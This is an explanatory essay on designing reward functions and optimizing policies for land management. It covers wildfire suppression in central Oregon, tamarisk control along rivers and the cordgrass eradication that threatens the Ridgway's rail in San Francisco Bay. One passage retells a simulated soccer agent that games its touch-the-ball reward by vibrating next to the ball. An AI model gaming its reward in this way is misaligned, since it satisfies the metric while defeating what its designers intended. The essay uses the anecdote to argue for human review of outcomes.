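| 1 | Will heavy rain or snow end the fire within 8 days? | None | Fixed at 8 |
| 2 | How many pixels of the landscape hold heavy fuel? | 2 | 0 to 1,000,000 |
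| 3 | How high is the ERC, the index of fuel dryness? | 4 | 0 to 100 |
| 4 | How close is the date to the start or end of the fire season? | 8 | 0 to 90 |

The number of thresholds doubles at each level because every branch has its own, so the dryness that triggers suppression can be lower when fuel is heavy than when it is light. The team chose eight days after talking to land managers and considering how far ahead forecasts are useful. It included the date because eastern Oregon often has rain in late spring and early autumn, so fires near either end of the season are less likely to burn for long.

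Suppose lightning starts a fire in late July and no rain is due. The thresholds in this example are invented. About 450,000 pixels hold heavy fuel, above the threshold of 400,000. The ERC is 82, above the threshold of 70 on that branch, and the date is more than 30 days from either end of the season, so the policy is to suppress the fire. Someone who objects can point to the ERC step and propose raising its threshold to 85. A neural network with thousands of weights might score better, but negotiators would have no comparable step to dispute.

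The paper makes little use of this advantage. It describes the four winning policies by the share of fires they suppress rather than by their thresholds, so a reader can't tell which fires a homeowner would be asked to accept.

The tree also does not account for a fire's location, so a fire on the side of the forest nearest La Pine gets the same recommendation as one on the far side if both start on the same day. The simulator has the next week's actual weather, whereas a manager has only a forecast. McGregor and colleagues do not describe adding forecast errors, so the policies may look better in simulation than they would in practice.

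### How SMAC finds the thresholds

To set the 14 thresholds, the team used SMAC, a general search method that Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown published in 2010. Many optimizers improve a policy by nudging its settings and following the slope uphill. That works badly here, because a threshold can often move a little without changing any decision, and then a slightly larger move changes several at once. SMAC needs only a score for each set of thresholds. It works in rounds:

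1. The surrogate generates 30 trajectories for each policy under test and returns their average discounted reward.
2. SMAC fits a random forest to all the scores so far. This is a set of ten regression trees, each of which sorts the tested policies into small groups with similar thresholds. To predict the score of an untested policy, SMAC finds the group it would join in each tree and takes the mean and variance of the scores there.
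3. SMAC generates 10,000 random sets of thresholds and adds ten more by searching near the best ones known.
4. It picks the five candidates with the highest expected improvement, according to the random forest.
5. It adds five more at random from the 10,000, whatever their predicted scores.
6. The surrogate scores all ten, and SMAC rebuilds the random forest with the new results.

Expected improvement measures how much a candidate is likely to raise the best value found so far. If that best value is f_max, and the random forest predicts a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ for the candidate, then:

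$$EI = \sigma\,[z\,\Phi(z) + \phi(z)], \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f_{max}}{\sigma}$$

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. Suppose the best policy so far scores 100. Candidate A has a predicted score of 99 with a standard deviation of 2, and candidate B has a predicted score of 95 with a standard deviation of 10. Both predictions are half a standard deviation below 100, so z is −0.5 for each. The expected improvement is about 0.4 for A and 2.0 for B. B is the better policy to test despite its lower predicted score, because it has a real chance of scoring well above 100, while A is unlikely to beat 100 by more than a few points.

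In practice, SMAC uses the expected square of the improvement, which shifts the choice further towards uncertain candidates. In this example, B's advantage over A grows from 5:1 to 25:1.

The five random candidates are included in case the random forest is badly wrong about a region that SMAC has barely tested. A search that only refines policies that already look good can favor one set of values over another by accident. *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2015) describes how this could happen with the slope-following optimizer the team used at the time. With the same reward function, that optimizer might stop at a policy that keeps suppression costs low if the programmer started it from suppressing every fire, or at one that is good for the ecology if the programmer started it from letting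 every fire burn.

A more common choice for step 2 is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby settings give similar scores. Someone has to specify how similar, and it would be strange to ask that of a home owner who only wants to change the penalty for smoke. A Gaussian process's computing time also grows with the cube of the number of policies tested, so doubling the tests takes eight times as long, while the random forest takes a little over twice as long.

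### One policy for three reward functions

| Reward function | What the best policy does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Lets almost all fires burn | Fire moves the forest towards its restoration target |
| Timber | Lets most fires burn | Harvests rise after fires |
| Composite | Very similar to politics and timber | Probably both of the above |
| Home owners | Suppresses about 80 percent | Less smoke, with some fires to keep the pine forest open |

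When McGregor and colleagues optimized for a single component, the best policy was usually to suppress everything or to let everything burn. With several components, the best policy was usually to do one of these by default, with exceptions for unusual fires. The home owner policy is the clearest example. Smoke alone would be a reason to suppress every fire, but the recreation component rewards open pine forest, which needs occasional fire.

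The 80 percent figure depends on the relative weights given to smoky days and open forest, which are unpublished. A higher smoke penalty would presumably raise it towards 100 percent. The home owner function also does not include the cost of suppression.

McGregor and colleagues conclude that timber and political interests "largely coincide". I would say only that the two reward functions favour the same action on the same forest, for different reasons. This is useful to a manager because a timber company and an agency could sign the same fire plan without first agreeing on what the forest is for. People fought mainly over that question in the Timber Wars, and a plan that avoids it is easier to get signed.

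This kind of agreement lasts only as long as both reasons hold. Once the forest reached its restoration target, the politics function would stop rewarding further thinning, but the timber function would still reward every extra log. The plan also covers only fires, and the simulator holds the logging rules fixed, so two groups that agree about fire could still disagree about harvests. Groups that agree to let most fires burn may also disagree about the large ones. A few large fires do much of the damage, and two policies can both let 90 percent of fires burn while treating those few differently.

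The composite result is more awkward for home owners, because the composite includes smoke and recreation but produced a policy close to the opposite of the one those two produced alone. Adding everyone's concerns together did not produce a compromise because the ecology and timber terms outweighed the rest. The sum has no explicit weights, so the units of measurement may have determined which terms dominated.

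It is also a little surprising that the optimizer did not recommend more firefighting under the politics function, which ignores the cost of suppression. Historians of the Forest Service have blamed heavy suppression partly on the agency's open-ended budget. In this simulation, the ecology term was strong enough to make letting fires burn the better choice even when suppression was free.

### Why timber companies would want fires

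The timber result is somewhat suspect. McGregor and colleagues write that all four policies agree with their intuition, but earlier in the paper they say they generally expect suppression to increase harvests. Houtman's team found in 2013 that counting burned timber changed their results from favoring letting fires burn to favoring suppression.

McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues (2017) proposed a test in *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes* based on the expectation that raising the value of timber should lead to more fire suppression. They start with a forest whose trees are worth so little that the best policy is never to suppress fires. Then they raise the value of harvests to billions of dollars and compute a new policy. If the policy doesn't change, they write, there is probably a bug. But the 2017 timber function rewards only harvests and low spending,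 and its best policy lets most fires burn.

The explanation also comes from the journal paper. When the forestry economists on the team compared two simple policies, they were surprised to find that letting every fire burn earned more reward than suppressing every fire. They traced this to a rule that based the maximum allowable harvest on how fast the trees were growing. Old trees grow slowly, so a large fire that made room for young, fast-growing trees raised the permitted harvest immediately, even though the new trees were not yet big enough to sell.

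The economists thought that the model might balance the rewards badly, or that the opposite of current practice might be better. After fixing some bugs, they found that the fire policy usually had little effect on the harvest, except when old growth dominated the landscape. With harvests roughly constant, letting fires burn was always the best policy in the model. They then tried other simulators of federal land and concluded that this result reflected the real trade-offs there. To find a more interesting problem, they suggested studying privately managed land or comparing several harvest levels.

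If they are right, the agreement between timber companies and the politics function holds for federal forests with this sort of harvest rule. It doesn't show what a company would want on its own land, where it can cut whatever it likes and loses a sale when a tree burns. On federal land, too, a change in the rule could end the agreement, even if the forest and what people want from it stayed the same.

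### Why the best score is too good

When the team checked the optimized policies with at least 50 runs each on the slow simulator, the surrogate's estimates all proved too high. McGregor and colleagues expected this, because a search through noisy scores tends to find a policy that is partly good and partly lucky. An invented example with five policies shows the effect:

| Policy | True value | Estimate | Error |
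|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| B | 100 | 103 | +3 |
| C | 100 | 98 | −2 |
| D | 100 | 108 | +8 |
| E | 102 | 99 | −3 |

The errors add up to zero, so the estimates are correct on average. But the optimizer reports the highest estimate, which is 108 for policy D. On new runs D will average 100, and the optimizer has already rejected E, the policy that was actually best.

More candidates make the problem worse. If the policies are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of five estimates is on average 1.2 standard deviations too high, the best of ten is 1.5 too high, and the best of a hundred is 2.5 too high. Each estimate here is an average of 30 trajectories, so its standard deviation is about 0.18 times the standard deviation across single trajectories. The top-scoring of a hundred equally good policies would then be overestimated by an average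 of about 0.45 single-trajectory standard deviations (2.5 × 0.18).

The estimates passed the team's check because they fell within the middle half of the simulated results, which for a bell curve means within 0.67 standard deviations of the centre. A winner whose estimate was this lucky would therefore still pass. These figures are only a rough guide, because the surrogate's estimates all draw on the same database and so their errors are surely not independent. It is safer to ignore the winning estimate and use the fresh runs, which the team had already done.

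McGregor and colleagues also used the slow simulator to score each optimized policy under every group's reward function, along with two simple rules, suppressing every fire and letting every fire burn. This comparison could be more useful in a negotiation than the four optimized policies themselves, because it shows how much each group would lose if another group's policy were adopted. They draw one firm conclusion from it, that the home owner policy was clearly better than all the others under the home owner reward function. A home owner with those values would so have good reason to resist the policy computed for timber companies.

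For the politics, timber and composite functions, 50 runs were not enough to determine which policy was best. This is unsurprising, because three of the optimized policies and one of the simple rules all let most fires burn. For these functions, a policy with 14 thresholds may therefore be no better than that simple rule.

With 50 runs per policy, two averages have to differ by about 0.4 of the spread between runs before the gap is clear. To detect a gap of 0.1 of the spread, the team would need about 800 runs per policy, or up to 5,600 hours of computing for each policy at seven hours a run.

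A more efficient way is to test both policies on the same sequence of lightning and weather, so that luck affects them equally. The MDPvis journal paper describes sessions in which McGregor and colleagues found that their simulator could not do this. Its random number generator ran differently depending on whether the policy suppressed a fire, so changing the policy also changed the later weather. In principle, a policy could have scored well because its decisions happened to produce milder summers.

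### Looking at the forest that results

MDPvis, the team's visualization program, was meant to help people find mistakes like these. It runs in a web browser. Controls at the top let users change the parameters of the reward function, simulator and policy, then compute a new policy or generate new trajectories. Histograms below the controls show the outcomes in a chosen year, and fan charts show them over the whole century. Clicking on a trajectory shows images of the landscape, including its timber and fuel. A comparison mode subtracts one set of trajectories from another to show where two policies differ.

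In their paper on SMAC, McGregor and colleagues propose that stakeholders use these tools together. A homeowner might double the penalty for smoke, compute the new policy and see how the forest would look 60 years later. If the undergrowth is so thick that they no longer want to walk there, the penalty was too high or the recreation term too weak. If the forest looks wrong in a way that no term measures, the reward function needs another term. The surrogate and SMAC were meant to make each round fast enough to run during a meeting, without a machine-learning researcher present.

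This approach relies on people recognizing a bad result more easily than they can write a good formula. McGregor and colleagues support it in the 2015 paper with a story from the computer scientist Andrew Ng about a simulated soccer player. Its programmers rewarded it for touching the ball because they expected possession to lead to goals. The optimized player stood next to the ball and vibrated, which produced the most touches but which anyone watching would recognize as a problem within seconds.

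The team's advice changed in the same direction. Both MDPvis papers list questions that a tester should ask, including whether the rewards reflect what stakeholders want. The 2015 version suggests checking this by looking at the numbers in the reward function, while the journal version suggests examining the rewards that individual trajectories earned, which is closer to what a person without mathematical training could do.

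Both papers also recommend changing the reward slightly and recomputing the policy. If the policy changes a lot, they advise against relying on it in the real world. The SMAC paper does not report such a test, and comparing the four wildfire reward functions doesn't provide one because they differ by whole components. The test would be particularly useful for the home owner policy, which balances two conflicting reward components.

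### Who used it

No published report appears to describe stakeholders using MDPvis or the optimized policies in a negotiation. The only user sessions on record involved forestry economists who co-authored the paper and worked with the doctoral student who built the program. McGregor and colleagues call the results "anecdotal evidence".

The sessions did show that looking at the output can expose serious errors. When the economists picked out the largest fires and viewed the maps, they discovered that fires were not spreading east or south from where they started. Rectangular patches of logging had hidden the odd shape of the smaller fires. The economists could also improve the computed policies by changing the settings by hand, so the old optimizer was not finding the best policy among those with similar settings. The probable cause was a division by zero in the code.

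Forestry experts could recognize all of these faults, and most were in the software. A homeowner would look for a different kind of fault, such as a concern missing from the reward. The sessions provide no evidence on whether an outsider could find one.

The papers also differ on who the program was for. The SMAC paper describes it as a tool for stakeholders who disagree. In the companion paper on the surrogate, McGregor and colleagues intend it for policy analysts and Forest Service land managers. In the journal paper, they exclude policy stakeholders, such as home owners, because designing for them would have limited what the program could offer everyone else. They wanted users willing to spend time learning how an MDP works.

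The public demonstration is even narrower. The MDPVIS website describes a wildfire example with rewards from harvested timber and costs from suppression, and doesn't mention smoke, habitat or recreation.

Sean McGregor, who did much of this work as a doctoral student, discussed it in a 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*. He described the final product as an interface for changing the values people place on a landscape, and recalled that setting the smoke penalty to zero very often changed the best policy. He did not mention a negotiation. When he explained the research, people would tell him how they planned to use it, and he often felt they had missed the point or expected more of the code than it could do. He worried that a land manager would follow his "wildfire assistant" and end up with a burned landscape. He said that making the work useful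 to society would have taken far more time than one doctorate allowed.

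## Planning invasive species control when control harms something else of value

McGregor and colleagues could not tell how close their wildfire policies came to the best possible one. Some of the same researchers at Oregon State University could prove a limit on the error for a smaller problem, the spread of tamarisk along rivers. The proof applies only to the reward function they wrote, in which tamarisk can only lower the reward. But one endangered bird nests in tamarisk, and another depends on an invasive cordgrass in San Francisco Bay, so removing either plant as fast as possible may harm the bird that uses it.

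### A river of reaches and slots

The tamarisk model of Taleghan and colleagues divides a river into reaches, the stretches between confluences, and each reach has a few slots that can each hold one plant. In a reach, the manager can do nothing, eradicate the tamarisk, or restore the reach by eradicating the tamarisk and planting natives in the empty slots. *Efficient Sampling for Simulator-Defined MDPs*, by Alkaee Taleghan, Hall and colleagues, uses another version of the model with a fourth action, planting natives without eradicating tamarisk.

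An attempt to kill a tamarisk works with probability 0.85, and a planted native survives with probability 0.65, so restoring turns a tamarisk slot into a native one only about 55 percent of the time. Between decisions, each plant dies with probability 0.2, and each survivor produces 100 seeds. A seed's relative chance of landing in a reach is multiplied by 0.5 for every reach it travels downstream and by 0.1 for every reach upstream. Seeds that land in an occupied slot die. In an empty slot, a randomly chosen arriving seed takes over, so cleared ground rarely stays empty for long.

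With two slots, a reach can be in six conditions: two tamarisks, two natives, two empty slots, or one of the three mixed pairs. Three such reaches have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 states. In general, E reaches with H slots each have this many:

$$\left[\frac{(H+1)(H+2)}{2}\right]^E$$

(The 2015 paper prints a different formula, but the state counts in its experiments match this one.) The number of possible actions also multiplies, because the manager chooses one of three treatments for each reach.

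| Reaches | Slots in each | States | Actions, no budget limit | Actions, one reach treated at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 216 | 27 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 100,000 | 243 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 billion | 59,049 | 21 |

A full table of transition probabilities for five reaches with three slots would have 2.4 trillion entries. Nobody can calculate them exactly, because seeds from every reach compete for every empty slot, but a simulator can easily draw random outcomes, so the planner has to estimate the probabilities from samples. In their experiments, Taleghan and colleagues also set a budget that let the manager treat only one reach per step.

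### What a PAC guarantee promises

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A planning method with this guarantee stops after a limited number of simulator calls and returns a policy π that satisfies:

$$P\left[\,|V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)| \le \varepsilon\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

V* is the value of the best possible policy, s₀ is the river's current state, and the user chooses ε and δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the method has at least a 95 percent chance of returning a policy whose expected total cost is within one unit of the minimum. The number of calls may grow only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the required accuracy.

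The method of Taleghan and colleagues keeps an upper and a lower limit on the long-run value of each action in each state it has explored. It then repeats these steps:

1. Work out the upper and lower limits for the starting state.
2. If they are less than ε apart, stop and return the policy with the best lower limits.
3. Otherwise, find the state and action for which one more sample should narrow that gap the most.
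4. Call the simulator once for that pair and update the limits.

Step 3 multiplies an estimate of how much a sample would reduce the uncertainty about a state-action pair by an estimate of how often a good policy would visit that state. Suppose a sample would narrow the limits by 2 units for a rare state, which the policy visits 0.1 times on average, and by 0.5 units for a common state, which it visits 4 times. The products are 0.2 and 2.0, so the method samples the common state. The best policy is not yet known, so the method estimates visits under an optimistic policy, which picks the action with the highest upper limit.

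The second improvement lowers the probability that a cautious planner must allow for outcomes the simulator has never produced. The standard formula sets this probability very high when there are many states. Taleghan and colleagues added a bound based on the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of outcomes seen exactly once by the number of samples. If 20 outcomes appear exactly once in 1,000 samples, the estimated chance of something new is 2 percent. Adding a margin for error at 95 percent confidence raises this to about 15 percent. For a network with 1,000 states, the standard formula would allow up to 59 percent. The lower bound is useful on a river because one step usually leads to only a few of the possible states.

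This tighter bound made an existing method more than three times as fast on the 216-state network and more than five times as fast on the 1,000-state one. Taleghan and colleagues report an overall reduction in simulator calls of 8 to 47 percent. Their best way of choosing samples outperformed the three alternatives, and its largest advantage ranged from 2.73 to 7.42 times across the test problems. The closest competitor often performed almost as well. On the 27-state river, it was at most 1.11 times slower. On the 216-state river, it needed about twice as many calls, but the new method took 13 times as long to process each call. The new method therefore saves time only when the simulator is slow, as the wildfire simulator is.

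The guarantee was also still far from useful on the larger river, a 216-state network with room for six plants. The narrowest gap plotted within a million calls is about four times the largest possible one-step reward. At the discount factor used, 0.9, all possible values lie within a range ten times that reward, so the method had ruled out a little over half of the range.

### Where to treat first

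Managers and earlier research offer several rules of thumb for deciding where to work first: treat the most invaded reaches, work from upstream to downstream, or attack the leading edge of the invasion. Hall, Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues compared such rules with computed policies in *Managing Invasive Species in a River Network* and found that the computed policies did much better in many situations. How well each rule did depended strongly on how far seeds travel and how well tamarisk competes, so none of the rules is safe to apply on every river.

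The computed policies show some of the reasons for this. In one example from Alkaee Taleghan and colleagues' slides, the best action is to eradicate and plant in the middle of the network, forming a barrier. In a second example, native plants already form part of that barrier, and the best place to act is a reach at the top of the river. A rule that evaluates one reach at a time would not account for what is growing in the others.

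The choice of treatment depends on whether seeds arrive from outside the river. If none do, eradication alone is enough in the example. If birds or fishermen keep bringing in tamarisk seeds, the policy is to plant natives, because each native plant occupies a slot that a new seed would need. Crews even plant natives along an empty river before any tamarisk appears, starting upstream. Waiting would cost more because the budget allows crews to treat only part of the river at once, and the untreated part keeps producing seed.

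Hall, Albers and colleagues (2018) reached similar conclusions with a fuller economic model in *Optimal Spatial-Dynamic Management of Stochastic Species Invasions*. Compared with the policies simpler models recommend, their policy used more restoration, concentrated work in highly connected places, and left the river less invaded.

A manager can't use a table of 100,000 states in the field, so a computed policy may need to be translated into a simple rule. In *Finding the best management policy to eradicate invasive species*, Nicol, Sabbadin and colleagues (2018) derived such a rule for springs in Queensland, Australia, where introduced mosquitofish threaten the red-finned blue-eye, a critically endangered fish that survives in only seven springs. They computed a near-optimal policy for treating several springs at once by breaking the network into each spring and its neighbours. They then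 used classification trees to find a few yes-or-no questions that reproduce most of the policy's decisions. The resulting rule is to treat every spring that has mosquitofish and the springs connected to it, except neighbours that hold red-finned blue-eyes.

In simulation, treating springs together reduced mosquitofish quickly even when each treatment often failed. But it was expensive, and managers had to keep it up. The method works best when each site has fewer than five neighbours. The rule is acceptable partly because it makes an exception for springs with red-finned blue-eyes, the fish the programme is meant to save.

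### A reward with no birds in it

The tamarisk reward includes only two kinds of cost, damage from the invasion and spending on treatment. Taleghan and colleagues chose the numbers themselves and do not report eliciting them from anyone. They want the policy to be explicit so that managers can discuss it with stakeholders and "convince them to adopt and execute the policy", but the reward is already fixed by then. They call the model stylized and the costs only approximately known, and the grant description on Grantome proposes varying those costs to study how the best policy changes. Hall and colleagues' slides on the river model list "richer objective functions" as future work.

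This reward gives no value to native plants themselves or to anything that lives in the trees, native or not. A bare riverbank scores the same as one lined with native trees, and the policy plants natives only to keep tamarisk out.

The US programme that released beetles against tamarisk was halted because the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher nests in the tree in parts of the southwestern United States. University of Delaware's *Conflicting conservation goals* (2014) describes the eradication programme as cancelled in the areas where tamarisk provides nesting habitat. In the river model, a reach with two tamarisks carries a penalty of 1.2 per step. To make the policy keep those trees for the flycatcher, a modeller would have to reward the nests by more than 1.2 per step, and probably a good deal more, because the trees also seed other reaches. The original reward also counts bare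 ground after eradication as a complete success, although it would be the worst outcome for the bird.

Managers' priorities can change the best plan even when no endangered species lives in the invader. *Invasive species control optimization as a dynamic spatial process* (2014) found that the long-run extent of buffelgrass, an invasive grass, depended on which resources managers most wanted to protect. Neighbouring managers with different priorities might therefore work against each other.

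### The cordgrass and the rail

In the early 1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers brought Atlantic cordgrass, *Spartina alterniflora*, to San Francisco Bay. It crossed with the native Pacific cordgrass, and the vigorous hybrids spread through the marshes. They cover the mudflats where shorebirds feed, clog flood channels and pollinate the native plants, producing more hybrids. The State Coastal Conservancy and the US Fish and Wildlife Service set up the Invasive Spartina Project in 2000 to eradicate the hybrids.

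By then an endangered bird, the California Ridgway's rail (formerly called the California clapper rail), was nesting in the hybrid. Development and the invasion had taken much of the rail's native habitat. Rail numbers fell as crews sprayed the hybrid.

Adam Lampert of UC Davis and colleagues published a model of this conflict in *Science* in 2014. According to the University of Delaware, where one of them worked, the manager in the model chooses how much hybrid to remove and how much native cordgrass to restore. The rail enters as a minimum amount of cover, and spending has to stay within a budget. If I is the area of invasive cordgrass, N the area of native cordgrass and H the minimum the rail needs, then in every year t:

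$$I_t + N_t \ge H$$

Without the rail to protect, the best plan was to eradicate the hybrid cordgrass as fast as possible. Protecting the rail meant slowing down until planting or natural recovery had supplied enough native cover. Suppose a marsh has 100 acres of hybrid cordgrass and no native cordgrass, its rails need 60 acres of cover, and native plants can reclaim 10 acres of cleared ground a year. Clearing all the hybrid at once would leave the rails without enough cover for six years.

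If only the invasion matters, crews clear all 100 acres in the first year. If the rail's minimum applies, they can clear only 40 acres in the first year and then 10 acres a year as native plants recover, so eradication takes seven years. A larger spraying budget would not shorten this, but planting natives to double their rate of recovery would cut it to four years, so the money is better spent on planting. Because clearing takes longer, the timing of the budget also has to change. Alan Hastings, a co-author, says in UC Davis' *When eradicating invasive species threatens endangered species recovery* that managers need more flexibility to spend over a longer period.

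This example leaves out the seed that the remaining hybrid produces each year, and that seed makes delay more expensive. The constraint also counts an acre of hybrid and an acre of native cordgrass as equal cover. Million Trees' *The Forever War on Non-Native Plants*, a blog post by an opponent of the eradication, argues that the hybrid grows taller and denser than the native and does not die back in winter. If so, rails may need more than one acre of native cordgrass to replace each acre of hybrid.

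### What managers did at the disputed marshes

The Fish and Wildlife Service restricted treatment at 11 areas in 2011 and 2012 to protect the rail. Crews kept spraying elsewhere, and according to Rohmer and Kerr's *2023-2024 Monitoring and Treatment Report* (2025), the total infestation fell from 805 net acres in 2005 to 20.7 in 2022. Net acres leave out the gaps between stems, so the ground that crews have to treat is usually five to ten times larger. By 2022, 87 percent of the remaining infestation was in six areas still under restriction.

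The Service reopened the marshes in stages. After dividing the 11 areas into 15, it allowed full treatment at nine of them in 2018. A ten-year permit issued in 2023 covered the other six.

| Marsh | During the restriction | Full treatment resumes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogswell B Main | Some spraying to stop seed, without killing the plants | 2023 | Hybrid down 94 percent after one season |
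| Fan Marsh Main | Almost no treatment | 2023 | Down 91 percent |
| Citation Marsh Central | Almost no treatment | 2023 | Down 85 percent |
| North Marsh | No treatment | 2025 | Had grown to 6.9 net acres, spread over about 60 |
| Arrowhead Marsh East and MLK New Marsh | Full treatment restricted | Due in 2027 | Depends on yearly rail counts |

Under the slow schedule that is optimal in Lampert's model, removal of the hybrid continues at the pace of native recovery, but during the pause it stopped at several of these marshes for more than a decade. At Fan Marsh and Citation Marsh, the hybrid took over most of the available habitat and covered more ground than it had in 2005. Seed from untreated marshes also reinfested neighbouring marshes that crews had cleared. The spraying at Cogswell was a useful compromise because it limited the spread while leaving the rails their cover.

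Since the reopening, the approach has been closer to the model's. The San Francisco Bay Restoration Authority's *Invasive Spartina Removal and Tidal Marsh Restoration Project Phase 2* (2025) reports that the project has planted about 620,000 native plants and built 82 small islands where rails can shelter at high tide. A new estimate of the rail population also helped the project argue for changes to the permit. Better information could change the restriction in this case because the Service had imposed it out of concern for the rail's numbers.

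Three other marshes at Cogswell, reopened under the 2018 permit, had lost an average of 98.6 percent of their hybrid and still had numerous rails in 2025. The total infestation was 19.0 acres in 2024. The Invasive Spartina Project's *Spring 2026 Update* (2026) reports a count of 715 rails in early 2026, up 13 percent from 633 at the same places a year earlier. The rise is encouraging, but one year's change could be chance, and some of the growth was at newly restored salt ponds rather than the disputed marshes. The company that coordinates the eradication also does most of the rail surveys. One purpose of those surveys is to check that the work does not harm more rails than the permit allows, according to the Invasive Spartina Project's *Fall 2025 Update* (2025).

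The last two marshes may be the hardest. Both are in San Leandro Bay, where most marshes are too low to support much marsh gumplant, the shrub the project plants as cover elsewhere. The project also does not expect to plant native cordgrass there until very little hybrid is left, because the two would cross again. Lampert's solution of having native cover ready before the hybrid is removed is therefore largely impossible there. It seems crews cannot finish the eradication without losing some cover for at least a few years.

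Protecting the rail also limits when crews can treat the hybrid each year. In most of the complex marshes, they cannot start until after 12 August because rails are breeding. After a wet winter, the hybrid can begin to die back early, and it then stops carrying herbicide down to its roots. Rohmer and Kerr report that early dieback shortened the effective season in 2017 and 2023, the only two years in which the total infestation grew.

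Some people still reject the goal. The Million Trees writer asked California's Wildlife Conservation Board in August 2024 to stop funding the project, which the writer blames for a 50 percent fall in rail numbers. By February 2025 the board was nevertheless contributing $2 million to the next phase. The project has taken leaders of a local bird group to see the San Leandro Bay marshes before treatment begins there.

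China is now removing the same cordgrass from its coasts, and the conflict may recur there. *The First Record of the Slaty‐Breasted Rail Lewinia striata* notes that the removal is meant only to leave bare tidal flats, with no replanting for birds that have come to depend on the grass. *Reforming Spartina alterniflora policies for sustainable coastal resilience* suggests mowing the grass into patches, which would leave some cover and some open mud.

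### A minimum number of birds or a value for each bird

A modeller can protect the rail in two ways. One is to add a weighted term, so that each rail counts for something in the reward. The other is to add a constraint, such as "never fewer than 70 rails", and maximize everything else within it. With b for the net benefit of control, n for the number of rails, w for the weight and N for the minimum, the two problems are:

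$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (b_t + w\,n_t)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t b_t\right] \;\text{ with } n_t \ge N \text{ for all } t$$

The invented plans below ignore timing and chance to keep the comparison simple. Benefit is in points, after subtracting the cost of the work.

| Plan | Benefit of control | Rails left | Score if a rail is worth 2 points | Same, if the benefit doubles |
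|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the hybrid | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Remove slowly and plant natives | 50 | 80 | **210** | 260 |
| Remove slowly without planting | 55 | 70 | 195 | 250 |
| Remove most of it at once | 75 | 60 | 195 | **270** |
| Remove all of it at once | 100 | 30 | 160 | 260 |

If each rail is worth 2 points, the best plan is to remove the hybrid slowly and plant natives, which leaves 80 rails. If rails are instead protected by a minimum of 70, the best plan skips the planting and leaves exactly 70. Rails above the minimum no longer add to the score, so the plan that leaves ten fewer scores 5 points higher.

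Now suppose the benefit of control doubles, perhaps because the hybrid threatens a large new restoration site. The plan with the best weighted score then removes most of the hybrid at once and leaves only 60 rails. The constrained plan does not change. The weighted term protected more rails than the constraint in the first case but fewer in this one, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the loss of rails in the weighted score.

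No weight on rails would make slow removal without planting, the plan selected under the constraint, the best option. It beats slow removal with planting only if a rail is worth less than half a point, and it beats removing most of the hybrid at once only if a rail is worth more than two points.

Setting a minimum still implies a trade-off between rails and points. Raising it from 70 to 80 loses 5 points, or half a point per rail, and lowering it to 60 gains 20 points, or 2 per rail. Officials who choose 70 accept those rates whether or not they have seen them. They may also disagree about the right minimum, just as people disagree about weights. *Quantitative modeling tools for invasive species management decisions* (Thompson, 2024) includes a study of flowering rush with several decision makers.

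Discounting creates another difference between giving the rail population a weight and setting a minimum for it. At 4 percent a year, a weighted term counts a rail alive in 50 years as about a seventh of a rail alive today, so the optimal plan may allow a distant decline in exchange for benefits now. A minimum applies in full every year, which is a good reason to use one when the species could go extinct, since later spending cannot reverse extinction. For example, Bode, Baker and Plein (2015) warn in *Eradicating down the food chain* that on islands with several invasive species, removing one at the wrong time can be disastrous for native species found nowhere else.

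But "never" is too strict for a model that includes chance. A run of bad winters could push the rails below 70 under any policy, and then no policy would satisfy the constraint, leaving no basis for choosing among them. A weighted term would still rank the policies. The usual remedy is to allow a small probability of falling below the minimum, and someone has to choose that probability. If the years are independent, a 1 percent risk each year adds up to about a 40 percent chance of at least one breach in 50 years.

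## Choosing one policy when the groups' weights differ

The search using the Deschutes simulator produced a separate fire policy for each reward function, but managers can apply only one policy to a forest at a time. Choosing one requires a rule for combining the groups' judgments, and common rules can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same forecasts.

In the invented example below, three groups score three policies from 0 to 1. The selective policy suppresses fires that threaten houses and lets most others burn.

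| Policy | Home owners | Timber companies | Ecologists | Sum | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress all | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Let all burn | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Selective | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The simplest rule is to add up the scores, which favors the selective policy by 2.3 to 2.2. Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest, to protect whichever group does worst. It also favors the selective policy, because no group scores it below 0.6.

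Minimax regret selects the policy that minimizes the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is its score for its favourite policy minus its score for the chosen one. Letting every fire burn gives home owners a regret of 0.8, while no group's regret exceeds 0.4 under the selective policy.

A majority vote would instead select letting every fire burn, by two votes to one, because timber companies and ecologists both prefer it. But a vote doesn't measure how strongly each group prefers a policy. If every fire burns, home owners lose 0.8 compared with the selective policy, while the other two groups together gain only 0.7.

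Other voting methods give different results. If each group approves every policy it scores at 0.5 or more, the selective policy gets three approvals and letting all fires burn gets two. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, those two policies tie at four points each. The result also depends on who gets a vote. Counting town and rural homeowners as separate groups would turn the majority for letting fires burn into a two-to-two tie.

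### Comparing one group's scores with another's

Suppose the timber companies had used a scale from 0 to 2, which doubles their scores to 0.6, 2.0 and 1.4. They still rank the policies in the same order and with the same relative gaps, but now letting all fires burn has the highest sum, 3.2 against 3.0. Multiplying the companies' original scores by any factor above about 1.33 has the same effect. Maximin is sensitive instead to where zero falls on each group's scale.

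| Change to the scores | Sum | Maximin | Minimax regret | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Selective | Selective | Selective | Let all burn |
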